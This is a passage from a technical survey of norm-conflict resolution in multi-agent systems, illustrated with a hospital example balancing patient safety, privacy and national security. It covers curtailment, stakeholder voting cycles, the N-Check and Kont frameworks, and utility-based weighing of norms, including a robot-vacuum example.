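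Repealing a norm should also undo the curtailments it caused. Otherwise, other norms would keep exceptions that no longer have a purpose. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore store the history of the norms. To remove a norm, the program returns to the point before that norm was adopted and adds all the later norms again, which also takes exponential time in the worst case.

Gaertner and colleagues reduce the work of rewriting by keeping each prohibition whole and attaching a list of exceptions. They also divide the system into activities, each with its own set of norms. In their example, an online marketplace, Rod manages a warehouse, and a norm in the delivery activity forbids him to deliver anything to a client called Jules. When Jules pays £400 for 350 kg of copper in the payment activity, Rod becomes obliged in the delivery activity to deliver it. The program adds this delivery to the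 prohibition's exceptions and leaves the rest of the prohibition in force.

Adding a norm this way takes a single pass through the activity's existing norms, so the time grows linearly with their number. But the norms have to be simpler, because the language doesn't include constraints and can't express an exception for, say, all deliveries above 100 kg. If a norm forbids exactly one delivery and an obligation requires it, the program deletes the prohibition, even though *lex specialis* might favour keeping it. The procedure for removing an obligation only updates lists of exceptions, so repealing the obligation later would not bring the prohibition back.

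Gaertner and colleagues argue that proving in advance that no conflict can ever arise is computationally intractable in general. Checking a single state of the marketplace is easy, but the ban on Rod's deliveries causes a conflict only once Jules pays. A designer would therefore have to check every state that the agents could reach through any sequence of actions.

Gaertner and colleagues make this argument precise by translating the system into a *Coloured Petri Net*, a model in which tokens carrying data move between places. Norms become tokens, and agents' actions move tokens or create new ones. The designer then has to determine whether the net can ever reach a state in which an obligation and a prohibition on the same action are in the same place. This is a version of the *reachability problem*, which is known to be very hard for Petri nets. Gaertner and colleagues conclude that systems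 need to resolve conflicts while running, but they hope to find restricted kinds of system, such as those without cycles, that designers can check in advance.

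## Why do these methods fall short when norms trade off?

The conflict between R2 and R3 is a good test of the methods described so far because there are two consistent ways to repair it. Under the *case specification*, physicians may disclose a file without consent once the agency has presented a case. Under the *consent specification*, the officer needs both a case and the patient's consent. Aydoğan and colleagues argue that earlier methods can't handle a choice like this one. They make several criticisms, some of which don't apply to every method.

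### When nobody has agreed on a priority

Two of the three legal principles are no use here. *Lex posterior* relies on the norms' dates, which mean little because the norms come from different authorities. *Lex superior* needs a ranking of the authorities, and the stakeholders haven't accepted one.

*Lex specialis* does give an answer, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether national security prevails over privacy, because the result depends on how carefully someone translated R2 into the notation. As printed, n2 has the antecedent "true" and n3 has the antecedent "case", so the authorization is the narrower norm and prevails as an exception to the ban. If n2 had the more accurate antecedent ¬consent, neither norm would be narrower and the principle would give no answer, since the agency can present a case about a patient who has consented, and a patient can withhold consent when there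 is no case.

Boer and Sileno explain in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* why this difficulty is general. Communities often have rules about which norm takes priority, but these rules work only as far as members can agree on them and accept the results.

Without a priority, Coco returns both answers, as its Theorem 1 implies. The conflict-graph method may pick between them at random, and curtailment programs fall back on a default, such as narrowing the newer norm. Returning both answers is more useful because it shows the designer that a decision is missing, which a random pick hides. If each physician's software made its own pick, one patient could keep a file from the officer while another could not.

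### When one norm wins outright

Even with an agreed priority, dropping the losing norm can do more damage than resolving the conflict requires. If the program drops n2, the officer can see the file, but physicians may also give it to anyone else. If it drops n3, the officer has no right to see any files, even those of patients who consent. Joyce notes this limit in argumentation methods, which can resolve a conflict only by admitting one norm and leaving out the other.

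Curtailment does less damage because the overridden norm stays in force outside the overlap. Inside the overlap, though, the other norm still applies in full and the overridden one has no effect. The case specification gives a patient under investigation no say, and the consent specification lets a suspect block the agency by refusing consent.

A new norm might serve both values better. In their experiment, Aydoğan and colleagues let negotiators choose from a list of conditions that includes a police warrant. With that condition, a norm could let the officer see a file if the agency has presented a case and either the patient consents or the police have a warrant. This would stop a suspect from blocking every request and the agency from opening files on its own authority. Curtailment can't produce this norm because it builds exceptions only from conditions already in the two norms, and neither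 n2 nor n3 includes a warrant.

Aydoğan and colleagues illustrate the point with a short negotiation. The agency asks for unrestricted access for all its staff, and the hospital replies with a ban. The agency then limits its request to national security cases, and the hospital narrows it to a single officer. Neither limit was in the opening offers. The result is in effect n3, which represents the agency's demand elsewhere in the paper but is a compromise here.

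### When both specifications are consistent

Many methods are designed to produce a set of norms without conflicts. Olson and colleagues describe earlier approaches as applying the priority principles repeatedly until no conflicts remain. But the case specification and the consent specification are already free of conflict, so both pass a consistency check, as would a specification with no norms.

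Norms can interfere with each other without contradicting each other. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) uses a classification by Hamner Hill that distinguishes a *normative contradiction*, where an agent can't comply with both norms, from a *normative collision*, where the norms are logically consistent but one prevents the other from serving its function. R1 and R2 collide if confidentiality slows treatment but doesn't prevent it.

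*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents N-Check, a tool that tests rules about how a system should behave for more than consistency. Stakeholders describe behaviour they want to be possible and behaviour that worries them. The rules are too *restrictive* if obeying them all makes a wanted behaviour impossible, and *insufficient* if a system can obey them all and still behave in a worrying way.

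Suppose the agency wants an officer to be able to read the file of a patient who has refused consent, and the legal department lists this behaviour as a worry. Every set of rules must then fail exactly one of the two tests. The case specification allows the behaviour, so it is insufficient for the legal department, while the consent specification excludes it and is too restrictive for the agency. N-Check would make the tradeoff visible, but the stakeholders would still need a way to compare the specifications, which Kont's relations provide.

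### When several parties decide

Most of the methods so far take their priorities from a single source. Alice ranks the people she owes something to, and one designer writes Coco's dominance rules. Aydoğan and colleagues object that such centralised methods don't represent all the parties equally. In the hospital, each stakeholder would write different rules.

An obvious remedy is to let the stakeholders vote. Aydoğan and colleagues specify only which value each stakeholder puts first, so the second and third places in this table are made up for illustration:

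| Stakeholder | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital administration | patient safety | privacy | national security |
| Legal department | privacy | national security | patient safety |
| Government agency | national security | patient safety | privacy |

If the stakeholders vote on two values at a time, every vote ends two to one:

- **Safety against privacy:** safety wins, with the votes of the hospital administration and the agency.
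- **Privacy against security:** privacy wins, with the votes of the hospital administration and the legal department.
- **Security against safety:** security wins, with the votes of the legal department and the agency.

The majority therefore prefers safety to privacy, privacy to security, and security to safety. These preferences form a cycle even though each stakeholder's own ranking is consistent. This is known as the Condorcet paradox.

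The stakeholders could vote between two of the values and then between the winner and the third, but the result would depend on the order. If they start with privacy against security, privacy wins and then loses to safety. If they start with safety against privacy, safety wins and then loses to security. The value left out of the first vote always wins the second, so whoever sets the order chooses the outcome.

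Whether the majority's preferences form a circle depends on how the stakeholders rank their second and third choices. Each stakeholder has a different favourite, so in a vote between two norms, the two stakeholders who favour them cancel out and the third decides. Two of the eight possible combinations of lower rankings produce a circle. If the legal department ranked safety above security, for example, there would be no circle, and the majority would rank safety first, privacy second and security third. Voting can therefore work, but even then, oddly, the government agency decides between patient safety and privacy.

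The circle also does no harm if the stakeholders need only two of the votes, as in the original example, where n1 and n3 don't conflict. The vote for safety over privacy would let physicians disclose information in an emergency, and the vote for privacy over security would require the patient's consent before an officer sees a file.

The third vote matters if n1 and n3 also conflict, which could happen when the officer needs a physician to retrieve and explain a file while emergency patients are waiting. The majority's preferences would then make n1 prevail over n2, n2 over n3, and n3 over n1. Coco can't use these priorities because it requires dominance to be a strict partial order. In a conflict graph, each norm would attack the next in a ring of three, so the empty set would be the only admissible one. An agent that uses preferred extensions would therefore drop all three norms, including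 the duty to treat patients.

Some earlier work combines several points of view. Santos and colleagues describe a logic by Cholvy and Garion that merges information by majority when nobody knows which source is most reliable. If two databases list John as a student and a third says he isn't one, the merged database lists him as a student. This works for a single fact, but if applied to the three rankings, it would accept all three majority preferences and so reproduce the circle.

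### When three norms clash only together

The detection methods in the 2017 survey by Santos and colleagues compare norms only in pairs, with one partial exception. BOID, an agent architecture, checks an agent's whole set of beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires for conflicts at once, but the only norms it can represent are obligations.

The limit to pairs could matter a great deal in the hospital. Suppose it adopts these three norms:

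- c(physician, hospital administration, emergency, consult specialist)
- c(physician, hospital administration, consult specialist, send history)
- p(physician, hospital administration, ¬consent, disclose information)

The first norm requires a physician to consult an outside specialist in an emergency. The second requires a physician who consults a specialist to send the patient's history, and the third forbids disclosure without consent.

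Now an unconscious patient arrives in an emergency. A physician can comply with any two of the norms:

- **First and second:** consult the specialist and send the history.
- **First and third:** consult the specialist without sending the history.
- **Second and third:** don't consult anyone.

The physician cannot comply with all three norms, because doing so would require sending the history, which discloses information. A program that compares norms two at a time would find no conflict, even if it included the rule that sending a history counts as disclosure.

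N-Check, a later tool, partly lifts this limit. Its rules have the form "when this happens, then do that, unless...". An earlier tool for the same language compared two rules at a time, whereas N-Check tests each rule against the whole set. It translates the rules into logic, and a solver searches for *situational conflicts*, in which the system has broken no rule yet but can't avoid breaking one later.

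Feng and colleagues tried N-Check on nine projects, including a dressing robot, a hospital triage system and drones that treat tree diseases. A lawyer, an ethicist, engineers and other stakeholders had written 233 rules and reviewed them by hand, but N-Check still found 20 situational conflicts, each involving two or three rules. The conflicts arose only in narrow circumstances, which helps explain why the reviewers had missed them. The test is reasonably realistic, although the stakeholders also co-wrote the paper.

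N-Check's search for situational conflicts would probably miss the hospital's three-way conflict, because it covers only cases where another rule blocks the required response itself. Here no norm forbids consulting a specialist, and the conflict arises only when the physician then has to send the history. The test for restrictive rules would reveal the problem, but only if the stakeholders had thought to list an emergency with an unconscious patient as something the rules must allow for.

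N-Check also checks requirements for one system at a time, not norms that hold between named agents. Some research on norms for agents also still defines a conflict as a relation between two norms, as Olson and colleagues do in their 2024 calculus.

Finding a three-way conflict doesn't resolve it. A dominance rule determines which of two conflicting norms prevails, but no two of these norms conflict, so the hospital has to decide whether to give up the consultation, the history or the patient's confidentiality. Similarly, stakeholders in the N-Check study found the diagnoses helpful but also wanted suggestions for how to fix the rules.

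### What an agreed exception can do

People often settle a tradeoff in advance by writing an exception. In one of the N-Check examples, a care robot must open the curtains on request unless the patient is underdressed. The patient's wishes trade off against the patient's privacy, but the rule already decides between them, so the robot has nothing to weigh. Such exceptions are common. The 233 rules contain 111 "unless" clauses, and the dressing robot alone has 39 of them in 31 rules.

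The hospital could do the same with an emergency clause:

- p(physician, hospital administration, ¬consent ∧ ¬emergency, disclose information)

The clause lifts the ban in an emergency, so R1 and R2 no longer conflict there. It also removes the three-way conflict and turns a tradeoff between patient safety and privacy into a clear-cut conflict that a very simple program can handle. American hospitals already have a legal exception for disclosures that treatment requires.

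A program can write the exception if the stakeholders have agreed which norm takes priority. Santos and colleagues describe a method by Boella and colleagues that adds a condition to the weaker norm, so that it applies only when the stronger norm's condition is absent. For example, if an emergency rule outranks the confidentiality rule, the program adds "and there is no emergency" to the confidentiality rule.

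But the stakeholders have to agree on the exception first, and they make the tradeoff when they do. The case specification also just adds an exception to the ban on disclosure, and the legal department doesn't want that exception. An exception helps with R1 and R2 because the parties can accept it, but R2 and R3 still trade off.

An exception can also cover more cases than stakeholders intended. Suppose a patient in an emergency is awake and refuses to let the outside specialist see her history. The emergency clause lifts the ban anyway. Stakeholders who were thinking of unconscious patients might reject this result and have to reopen the question.

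Exceptions are worth the effort under Boer and Sileno's account of values, in which a norm performs well if people follow it where it is useful and it gives way when more important values are at stake. A hospital could therefore have perfect compliance with a badly written confidentiality rule. But someone has to decide which value is more important in each situation, and the hospital's stakeholders disagree about that.

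### How far the criticism holds

Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that earlier work resolves conflicts by "adopting one norm or another". This is too broad. Curtailment rewrites norms, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, and *Norm Refinement* lets the parties to a contract renegotiate them. Santos and colleagues describe several other methods that do more than pick a winner:

- **Ending a norm early.** Şensoy's group uses a planning program to find actions that would make one of the conflicting norms expire. If the ban on disclosure expired when a relative gave consent, a physician could phone the relative and then share the history. This would serve both safety and privacy.
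- **Delegating a task.** Günay and Yolum let agents pass some commitments on to others who have the time and resources. If a records clerk could explain the file to the officer, the physician could keep treating patients, and n1 and n3 would no longer conflict.
- **Adding up motivations.** In ANA, an agent architecture by dos Santos Neto and colleagues, an agent compares the total value of fulfilling the first norm and violating the second with the total value of doing the reverse. The totals include rewards and punishments.

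Suppose a physician's agent using ANA assigns 8 to treating a patient and −5 to the punishment for disclosure. It assigns 4 to confidentiality and −6 to the punishment for failing to treat. Treating the patient scores 8 − 5 = 3, and keeping the information confidential scores 4 − 6 = −2, so the agent chooses treatment. ANA therefore weighs one norm against another, but the agent still follows one of them in full, and the numbers represent only that agent's motivations.

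The criticism is strongest on two other points. First, few of these methods give several parties an equal say. Delegation and early expiry can sometimes avoid the need for a choice, but they don't help if the legal department and the agency want opposite things for the same patient. Second, the methods mostly leave out what the norms are for. Santos and colleagues themselves call the lack of work on ethical and moral aspects of norm conflicts an important gap.

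Researchers had also studied negotiation over norms before 2021. Aydoğan and colleagues criticise the earlier work they cite for leaving out the parties' preferences or their strategies for making offers. In their own experiment, two parties negotiated over a single norm, so neither a voting circle nor a three-way conflict could arise. They leave negotiations with more parties and more norms to future work.

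## How can rival sets of norms be compared?

Some design tools, such as N-Check and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), look for faults in a single set of rules. LEGOS-SLEEC is an editor in which people such as lawyers and ethicists can write and debug rules. Kont, the framework by Kafalı and colleagues, instead compares several sets of norms. It assumes that each specification is already consistent, so it suits a choice like the one between the case and consent specifications.

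### Liveness and safety

Kont rates specifications on *liveness* and *safety*. For ordinary computer programs, liveness means that something good eventually happens in every run, and safety means that nothing bad ever happens. No specification can guarantee either if autonomous agents can break its norms, so Kafalı and colleagues weaken both definitions. Liveness now means that good things happen or someone is accountable for the failure, and safety means that someone is accountable for anything bad that happens. For example, liveness might require that physicians can always open patients' records, with the network administrators accountable for any downtime. Safety might require that patients' information stays private, with the hospital administration accountable for any disclosure.

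Designers can plot specifications on a chart with liveness on one axis and safety on the other. They can improve some specifications on one dimension without worsening the other. The rest are *Pareto-optimal*, which means any improvement on one dimension makes the other worse. These lie along a curve at the outer edge of the plotted points.

Kafalı and colleagues illustrate the chart with a suboptimal starting point and four moves. The starting point is a single authorization:

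- a(physician, hospital, authenticate ∧ expert, operate)

Expert physicians are allowed to operate once they have proved their identity to the hospital's computer system. This works in regular practice, but after a disaster, physicians from other hospitals can't prove their identity to the system and so can't help.

| Move | Change to the norms | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Add a(physician, hospital, true, disclose) | Safety falls because physicians may disclose patients' information. Liveness stays the same. |
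| Gain | Replace the starting norm with a(physician, hospital, state authenticate ∧ expert, operate) | Liveness rises because physicians from across the state can help. Safety stays the same because they must still be experts. |
| Boost | Replace the starting norm with a(physician, hospital, credentials, operate) and p(physician, hospital, ¬credentials, open records) | Liveness rises because a central registry can vouch for any available physician. Safety rises because of the new ban. |
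| Tradeoff | After the boost, widen the authorization to a(physician, hospital, credentials ∨ international, operate) | Liveness rises because physicians from abroad can help. Safety falls because they are harder to hold accountable. |

Only the last move is a tradeoff, because it starts from a specification that is already optimal. These ratings are informal. For example, the gain leaves safety unchanged only if identity checks elsewhere in the state are as reliable as the hospital's own.

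### Norm strength

To make the comparison exact, Kont begins with individual norms. One norm is *stronger* than another of the same type between the same parties if it is in force whenever the other is, and if satisfying it also satisfies the other. These examples from Kafalı and colleagues leave out the parties:

| Type | Stronger norm | Weaker norm |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | c(true, operate ∧ clinic) | c(emergency, operate) |
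| Prohibition | p(true, consult ∨ disclose) | p(¬emergency, disclose) |
| Authorization | a(authenticate ∨ consent, open records) | a(consent, open records) |

In each row, the stronger norm applies in more situations. A commitment is also stronger when its consequent is more specific, because a physician who must both operate and do clinic duty has more to do than one who must only operate. Prohibitions and authorizations are stronger when their consequents are more general. A ban on consulting or disclosing rules out more than a ban on disclosing, and an entitlement to open records or operate allows more than an entitlement to open records.

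The definition doesn't quite fit authorizations. A physician authorized to open records or operate can satisfy that authorization by operating, but operating doesn't satisfy the narrower authorization to open records. *Desen*, a later framework for designing specifications, avoids this problem by defining strength separately for each type of norm, based on the implications between antecedents and between consequents (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2019). Aydoğan and colleagues kept the original definition when they reused norm strength in Nova.

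Many norms are incomparable. A ban on disclosure in emergencies is neither stronger nor weaker than a ban on disclosure at all other times.

A specification in Kont automatically includes every norm weaker than one the designer wrote. A hospital that forbids both consulting and disclosing therefore also has a norm against disclosing. So when Kont checks whether one specification contains the norms of another, a stronger version of each norm is enough.

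### Operating modes and flexibility

A condition in a norm can be harmless or a serious obstacle, depending on how easily agents can meet it. Kont therefore compares specifications within an *operating mode*, which lists what each agent can do in a certain kind of situation. For example, patients can consent and physicians can authenticate in regular practice, but patients can't consent in a medical emergency and physicians can't authenticate in a server failure.

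A specification *enables* an outcome in a given mode if it authorizes an agent to bring the outcome about and the agents can meet the authorization's antecedent. They can meet it if it is "true", if someone has the ability to bring it about, or if the specification enables it through another authorization. The printed definition counts only the authorized agent's abilities. But in their main example, Kafalı and colleagues count a patient's ability to consent towards a physician's authorization to operate, which makes more sense.

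One specification is *as flexible as* another in a mode if it enables everything the other enables. It is *more flexible* if the reverse isn't also true. The example compares these two specifications:

- N2 = {a(physician, hospital, true, open records)}
- N3 = {a(physician, hospital, authenticate, open records), a(physician, patient, consent, operate)}

In regular practice, N2 lets physicians open records. N3 also lets them open records, because they can authenticate, and lets them operate, because patients can consent. N3 is therefore more flexible, even though its authorization to open records is weaker than N2's.

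Kafalı and colleagues stop at regular practice, but applying the same test to their other two modes gives different results:

| Mode | N2 enables | N3 enables | More flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | opening records | opening records and operating | N3 |
| Server failure | opening records | operating | neither |
| Medical emergency | opening records | opening records | neither (they are equal) |

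Under N3, physicians can't meet the condition for opening records during a server failure, but patients can still consent to operations. N2 opens the records to everyone but never authorizes an operation. Each specification enables something that the other doesn't, so neither is at least as flexible as the other.

Kont can also compare specifications across all modes. For one specification to be as flexible as another overall, it has to be as flexible in every possible mode, however rare. N3 fails this test because of the server failure, and N2 fails it because of regular practice. A hospital whose servers fail for an hour a year might reasonably choose N3 anyway, but Kont doesn't account for how often each mode occurs.

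### More live and safer specifications

Liveness depends on commitments, unlike flexibility, which depends on authorizations. One specification is *as live as* another if it contains every commitment in the other that leads to a desired outcome and has an antecedent agents can meet. In one example, N4 commits physicians to prescribing drugs once they have authenticated, while N5 commits them unconditionally to both prescribing drugs and treating patients. N5 is more live because its commitment is stronger.

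To determine whether one specification is *as safe as* another, Kont applies the same test to prohibitions and undesired outcomes. N6 forbids disclosing patients' information, and N7 forbids disclosing it and consulting colleagues. Kafalı and colleagues conclude that N7 is safer when disclosure is the undesired outcome. Under their printed definition, though, N7 is safer only if consulting is also undesired. Otherwise, the two specifications are equally safe. That seems the better answer, because banning something harmless doesn't make a hospital safer.

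The relations may also fail to reflect the harm a ban causes. Neither N6 nor N7 contains any commitments, so they count as equally live even if patients suffer when physicians can't consult one another. The designer can make this harm visible by listing consultation as a desired outcome and committing physicians to it. The designer would then have to remove that commitment before adopting N7, because a consistent specification can't require and forbid the same thing.

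Neither R2 nor R3 is better on all of these relations. The case specification has the stronger authorization, because the officer needs only a case. The consent specification has the stronger prohibition, because it forbids disclosure without consent even after the agency has presented a case. If patients are unconscious, only the case specification lets the officer see a file, so it is more flexible in that mode.

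The consent specification should rate as safer, but Kont's safety test doesn't cover its prohibition. A mode lists only what agents can bring about, so "no consent", which is an absence, doesn't count as a condition that agents can meet. The boost in the design space has the same problem because its ban applies to physicians without credentials. A designer could replace "no consent" with a positive condition, such as the patient refusing, but that would leave out unconscious patients.

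A mode also describes what agents can do, not what they choose to do. Patients in regular practice can consent, so both specifications enable the officer to see their files. This hides the main disagreement between the legal department and the agency, over patients who could consent but refuse. The designer would need to add a separate mode for those patients. With both changes, Kont would rate the case specification as more flexible and the consent specification as safer, which describes the tradeoff correctly but doesn't resolve it.

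### Design patterns and scores

Kont also helps designers write specifications with patterns that turn requirements into norms. The *Gateway* pattern combines a condition and a desired outcome into an authorization, and *Achievement* combines them into a commitment. *Guard* combines a condition and an undesired outcome into a prohibition. For example, *Achievement* can produce the commitment c(physician, hospital, emergency, operate).

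Two other patterns change where an existing specification falls on the chart. *Progress* adds a stronger commitment, and *Fortify* adds a stronger prohibition. For example, Progress could extend the commitment above to c(physician, hospital, emergency ∨ consent, treat ∧ operate). This makes the specification more live but possibly less safe, so the designer has to check its safety.

Kafalı and colleagues tested their approach on emergency care. Their program generated costs for surgical procedures and worked out which ones a hospital could support under a strict specification and a relaxed one. They calculated two scores:

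- **Liveness:** the number of supported procedures divided by 48, the number that a hospital with no restrictions could support.
- **Safety:** 1 minus the share of supported procedures that outside physicians perform.

| Mode | Strict: liveness | Strict: safety | Relaxed: liveness | Relaxed: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Medical emergency | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
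| Server failure | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

In regular practice, both specifications support nine procedures. In a medical emergency, the strict one supports five and the relaxed one supports 35. The safety score of 0.14 implies that outside physicians perform about 30 of those 35.

The paper presents the change from strict to relaxed as an example of a gain, which shouldn't reduce safety, but the safety scores fall sharply in two of the three modes. The documentation for the program, the Multiagent Systems and Service-Oriented Computing Laboratory's *Kontes*, explains why. The strict specification requires physicians to authenticate at this hospital, be experts and obtain the patient's consent. The relaxed one accepts authentication at any hospital, doesn't require consent and lets physicians vouch for their own expertise. It therefore removes far more protection than the gain in the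 design space, which changed only where physicians authenticate.

The safety score is also crude. It counts every operation by an outside physician as a bad outcome, even if the operation goes well and nobody discloses anything. In the server failure, the strict specification gets a perfect score although the hospital can't operate on anyone and the formula would divide zero by zero. The experiment shows that the mode can change a comparison dramatically, but it is weak evidence of how safe either specification would be for patients.

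### Choosing among optimal specifications

Kont can rule out a specification if another is better on one dimension and no worse on the other. It can also identify the modes in which the remaining specifications differ. But it has no rule for choosing between two optimal specifications, because that depends on how much safety a stakeholder would give up for more liveness. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) notes that methods for deciding when values should override a norm usually rely on a ranking of the values, an optimization or a threshold. Kont's comparisons don't provide any of these.

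One way to choose is to have a program find the optimal options and then let the agents vote on them. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, try this with a model called NOVA, which is unrelated to the negotiation framework of the same name. In their example, a government taxes five groups of citizens, from the poorest to the richest, and redistributes the money. The norms set each group's tax rate and share of the proceeds, the rate at which the government catches tax evaders, and the fine for evasion. The government values equality, and most of the groups have values of their own.

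The program starts with random settings for the norms and simulates their effects. It then uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects settings, to look for Pareto-optimal ones. Each citizen votes for one of these, and the option with the most votes wins.

The decision this produces isn't necessarily a good one. In the formula as Riad and colleagues print it, each agent gives most weight to one norm setting, such as a tax rate, and favours options where that setting is high, so someone who wants a lower tax rate can't vote for it directly. Voting may also fail to produce a winner in a small group. If the hospital's three stakeholders each preferred a different specification, three options would tie with one vote each.

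### Adding software controls

Desen extends the comparison to specifications that combine norms with technical mechanisms. For example, a hospital can forbid physicians to publish patients' information online, or install software that prevents it. Kafalı and colleagues assume that mechanisms cost more to implement than norms but carry less risk, because people are more likely to break a norm than software is to fail. Designers therefore have to trade off cost against risk, as well as liveness against safety.

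Desen uses a *model checker*, a program that explores the states a system can reach, to test whether the stakeholders' requirements hold when everyone complies with the norms. If the requirements don't hold, the designer can apply patterns that strengthen or weaken norms, or replace norms with mechanisms and vice versa. With the *Normify* pattern, for example, a computer could log out an inactive physician after two hours instead of 15 minutes. In return, the physician commits to logging out before leaving the computer unattended.

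Kafalı and colleagues tested the patterns with 32 computer science graduate students, who repaired specifications on paper. On average, 67% of the norms written by students with the patterns matched the researchers' solution, compared with 62% for students without them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among students who knew nothing about norms beforehand, the figures were 78% and 58%, a significant difference. The patterns may help beginners, but the study measured agreement with a single model answer, and a real tradeoff has more than one defensible answer.

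A simulation gives a better picture of the options. It models a town of 100 residents with one hospital, where outbreaks can cause emergencies and bring in outside physicians. Kafalı and colleagues compared five specifications under eight sets of conditions:

| Specification | Average unauthorized disclosures | Survival and health scores |
|---|---|---|
| Norms only | 0.97 | 56.91 and 44.97 |
| Mechanisms only | none | 34.48 and 28.11 |
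| Mixed | 0.19 | 59.15 and 46.65 |
| Students with patterns | 0.95 | 61.71 and 48.75 |
| Students without patterns | 0.97 | 57.63 and 45.55 |

The last column gives the number of residents still alive and the community's average health, both out of 100. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which score is which, but the specifications rank in the same order on both.

In the mixed specification, software stops physicians from publishing patients' information, and norms govern what physicians tell outside physicians and families. On these averages, it does better on every measure than the norms-only specification and the one by students without patterns, so a designer could discard those two. The remaining three are Pareto-optimal within this group. Using only mechanisms prevents all disclosures, but many more patients die because the software sometimes fails while physicians are treating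 critically ill patients.

The specification students wrote with patterns has the best survival and health scores, but its lead over the mixed specification isn't statistically significant. It also benefits from the simulation's assumption that critically ill patients have a 25% chance of recovering faster if their families know, because it commits physicians to informing families in emergencies. More fundamentally, the specification as printed authorizes physicians to inform families at any time but forbids them to do so outside emergencies, so Kont would reject it as inconsistent.

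If the hospital discards that specification too, it has to choose between the mixed one and the one that uses only mechanisms. Most people would probably accept a few disclosures to save so many lives, but a legal department that put privacy above everything else would choose mechanisms alone.

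## Can a designer or an agent weigh the norms against each other?

Kont can shorten a list of specifications, but it can't choose between two optimal ones. One way to choose is to assign numbers to the norms, or to the values behind them, and compare the totals. A designer can do this once for the whole system, or an agent can do it whenever its norms conflict.

### Adding up motives

The ANA agent from the earlier example weighs the norms using its own motivations. For each option, it subtracts the number for the norm it would violate from the number for the norm it would fulfil. Treating the patient scores 8 − 5 = 3, and keeping the information confidential scores 4 − 6 = −2.

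According to Santos and colleagues, an ANA agent derives such numbers from its motivations, which are positive or negative for each state it might bring about. The value of an obligation to reach a state equals the agent's motivation for that state, and the value of a ban is the negative of that motivation. A physician's agent with a motivation of −4 towards disclosure therefore gives the ban on disclosure a value of 4. The agent then adds its motivation for any reward. The value of violating a norm comes only from the punishment.

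NBDI, a related architecture, gives no credit for obeying a ban on something the agent doesn't want to do anyway. Under this rule, confidentiality would score 0 − 6 = −6, and the case for treatment would look much stronger even though nothing about the patient has changed.

An agent's choice depends on the punishments as well as the norms. If the punishment for disclosure rises from 5 to 10, both choices in the ANA example score −2 and the agent can pick either. At 11, it keeps the information confidential. A hospital can therefore change what its agents do by revising sanctions, but the agents consider the patient's interests only as far as the sanctions or their own motivations reflect them.

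In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) apply the same idea to whole plans. A plan's utility is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the penalties for the norms it violates. A norm comes into force again each time its trigger occurs, so one plan can incur the same penalty several times. Their program generates every possible plan, including those that break norms, and keeps the ones with the highest utility.

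In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. Building a shelter too soon after a shock costs 5, and failing to stop the water supply promptly after detecting poison costs 10. If the agent can set up the camp only by building the shelter too soon, a plan that includes both the camp and the hospital scores 25 + 18 − 5 = 38. Running the hospital alone scores 25, so the agent breaks the rule against building too soon.

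That seems reasonable, but the same arithmetic can justify much worse plans. The hospital needs water, and if it couldn't open without the supply, the agent would get more utility by continuing to distribute water after detecting poison, because 25 + 18 − 10 = 33 is more than the 18 for the camp alone. The penalty of 10 is clearly too low there. The method also requires every plan to achieve at least one goal, so if all the plans have negative utility, the agent chooses the least bad one instead of doing nothing.

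### Weighing norms when the outcome is uncertain

Shams and colleagues assume that the agent knows what its actions will do. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, instead model the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action can lead to different states with known probabilities.

They write each norm in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, and give it a weight. Their test case is a robot vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. It has four norms:

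- Keep all rooms clean at all times (weight 1).
- Never get damaged (weight 200).
- Never injure people or allow them to be injured (weight 40,000).
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).

The robot can't always obey all of these norms, since it has to stop cleaning to recharge. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let it *suspend* a norm for one time step, with a penalty equal to the norm's weight. An automaton, a simple machine that moves between states, tracks compliance with each norm. While a norm is suspended, its automaton stays in its current state, as if that step had not happened. Penalties are discounted by a factor of 0.99 for each step into the future. The program then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty by repeatedly updating its estimate for each state from the estimates for the states that could follow.

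In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, and it suspends that norm now and then to recharge. The other three scenarios involve real choices:

| Scenario | Cost of each option | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but will dry up in three steps | wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | waits |
| Broken glass that could injure the person | leave it for one step: at least 5,001; vacuum: 200 | vacuums, despite the damage |
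| Broken glass, and a person on the phone whom the robot can warn | leave it without a warning: at least 5,001; vacuum: 200; warn and leave it: 103.96 | interrupts the call |

The 5,001 is 1 + 40,000 × 0.125, where 0.125 is the probability that the person enters the room in the next step. In the last scenario, the robot needs one step to reach the person, who will still be on the phone with a probability of 0.8, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot then leaves the glass on the floor, which suspends the cleaning norm forever. Because of discounting, this costs only 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100.

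All four results look sensible, but the last depends on the exact weight and discount factor. If the cleaning norm had a weight of 2 instead of 1, the weighted violations from warning would total 203.96 and the robot would vacuum up the glass. The same would happen if the weight stayed at 1 and the discount factor rose from 0.99 to 0.995, which would make the total 203.98. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

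The time and memory the method needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms, because the robot has to decide at every step whether to keep or suspend each one. Four norms give 16 combinations, and 20 give more than a million.

### Choosing the most coherent set

These methods give each norm its own weight, but norms can also support each other. Criado, Black and Luck account for this in *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, using the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence. The agent builds a graph in which positive links join elements that support each other and negative links join elements that conflict. It then looks for the set of norms that best fits the links.

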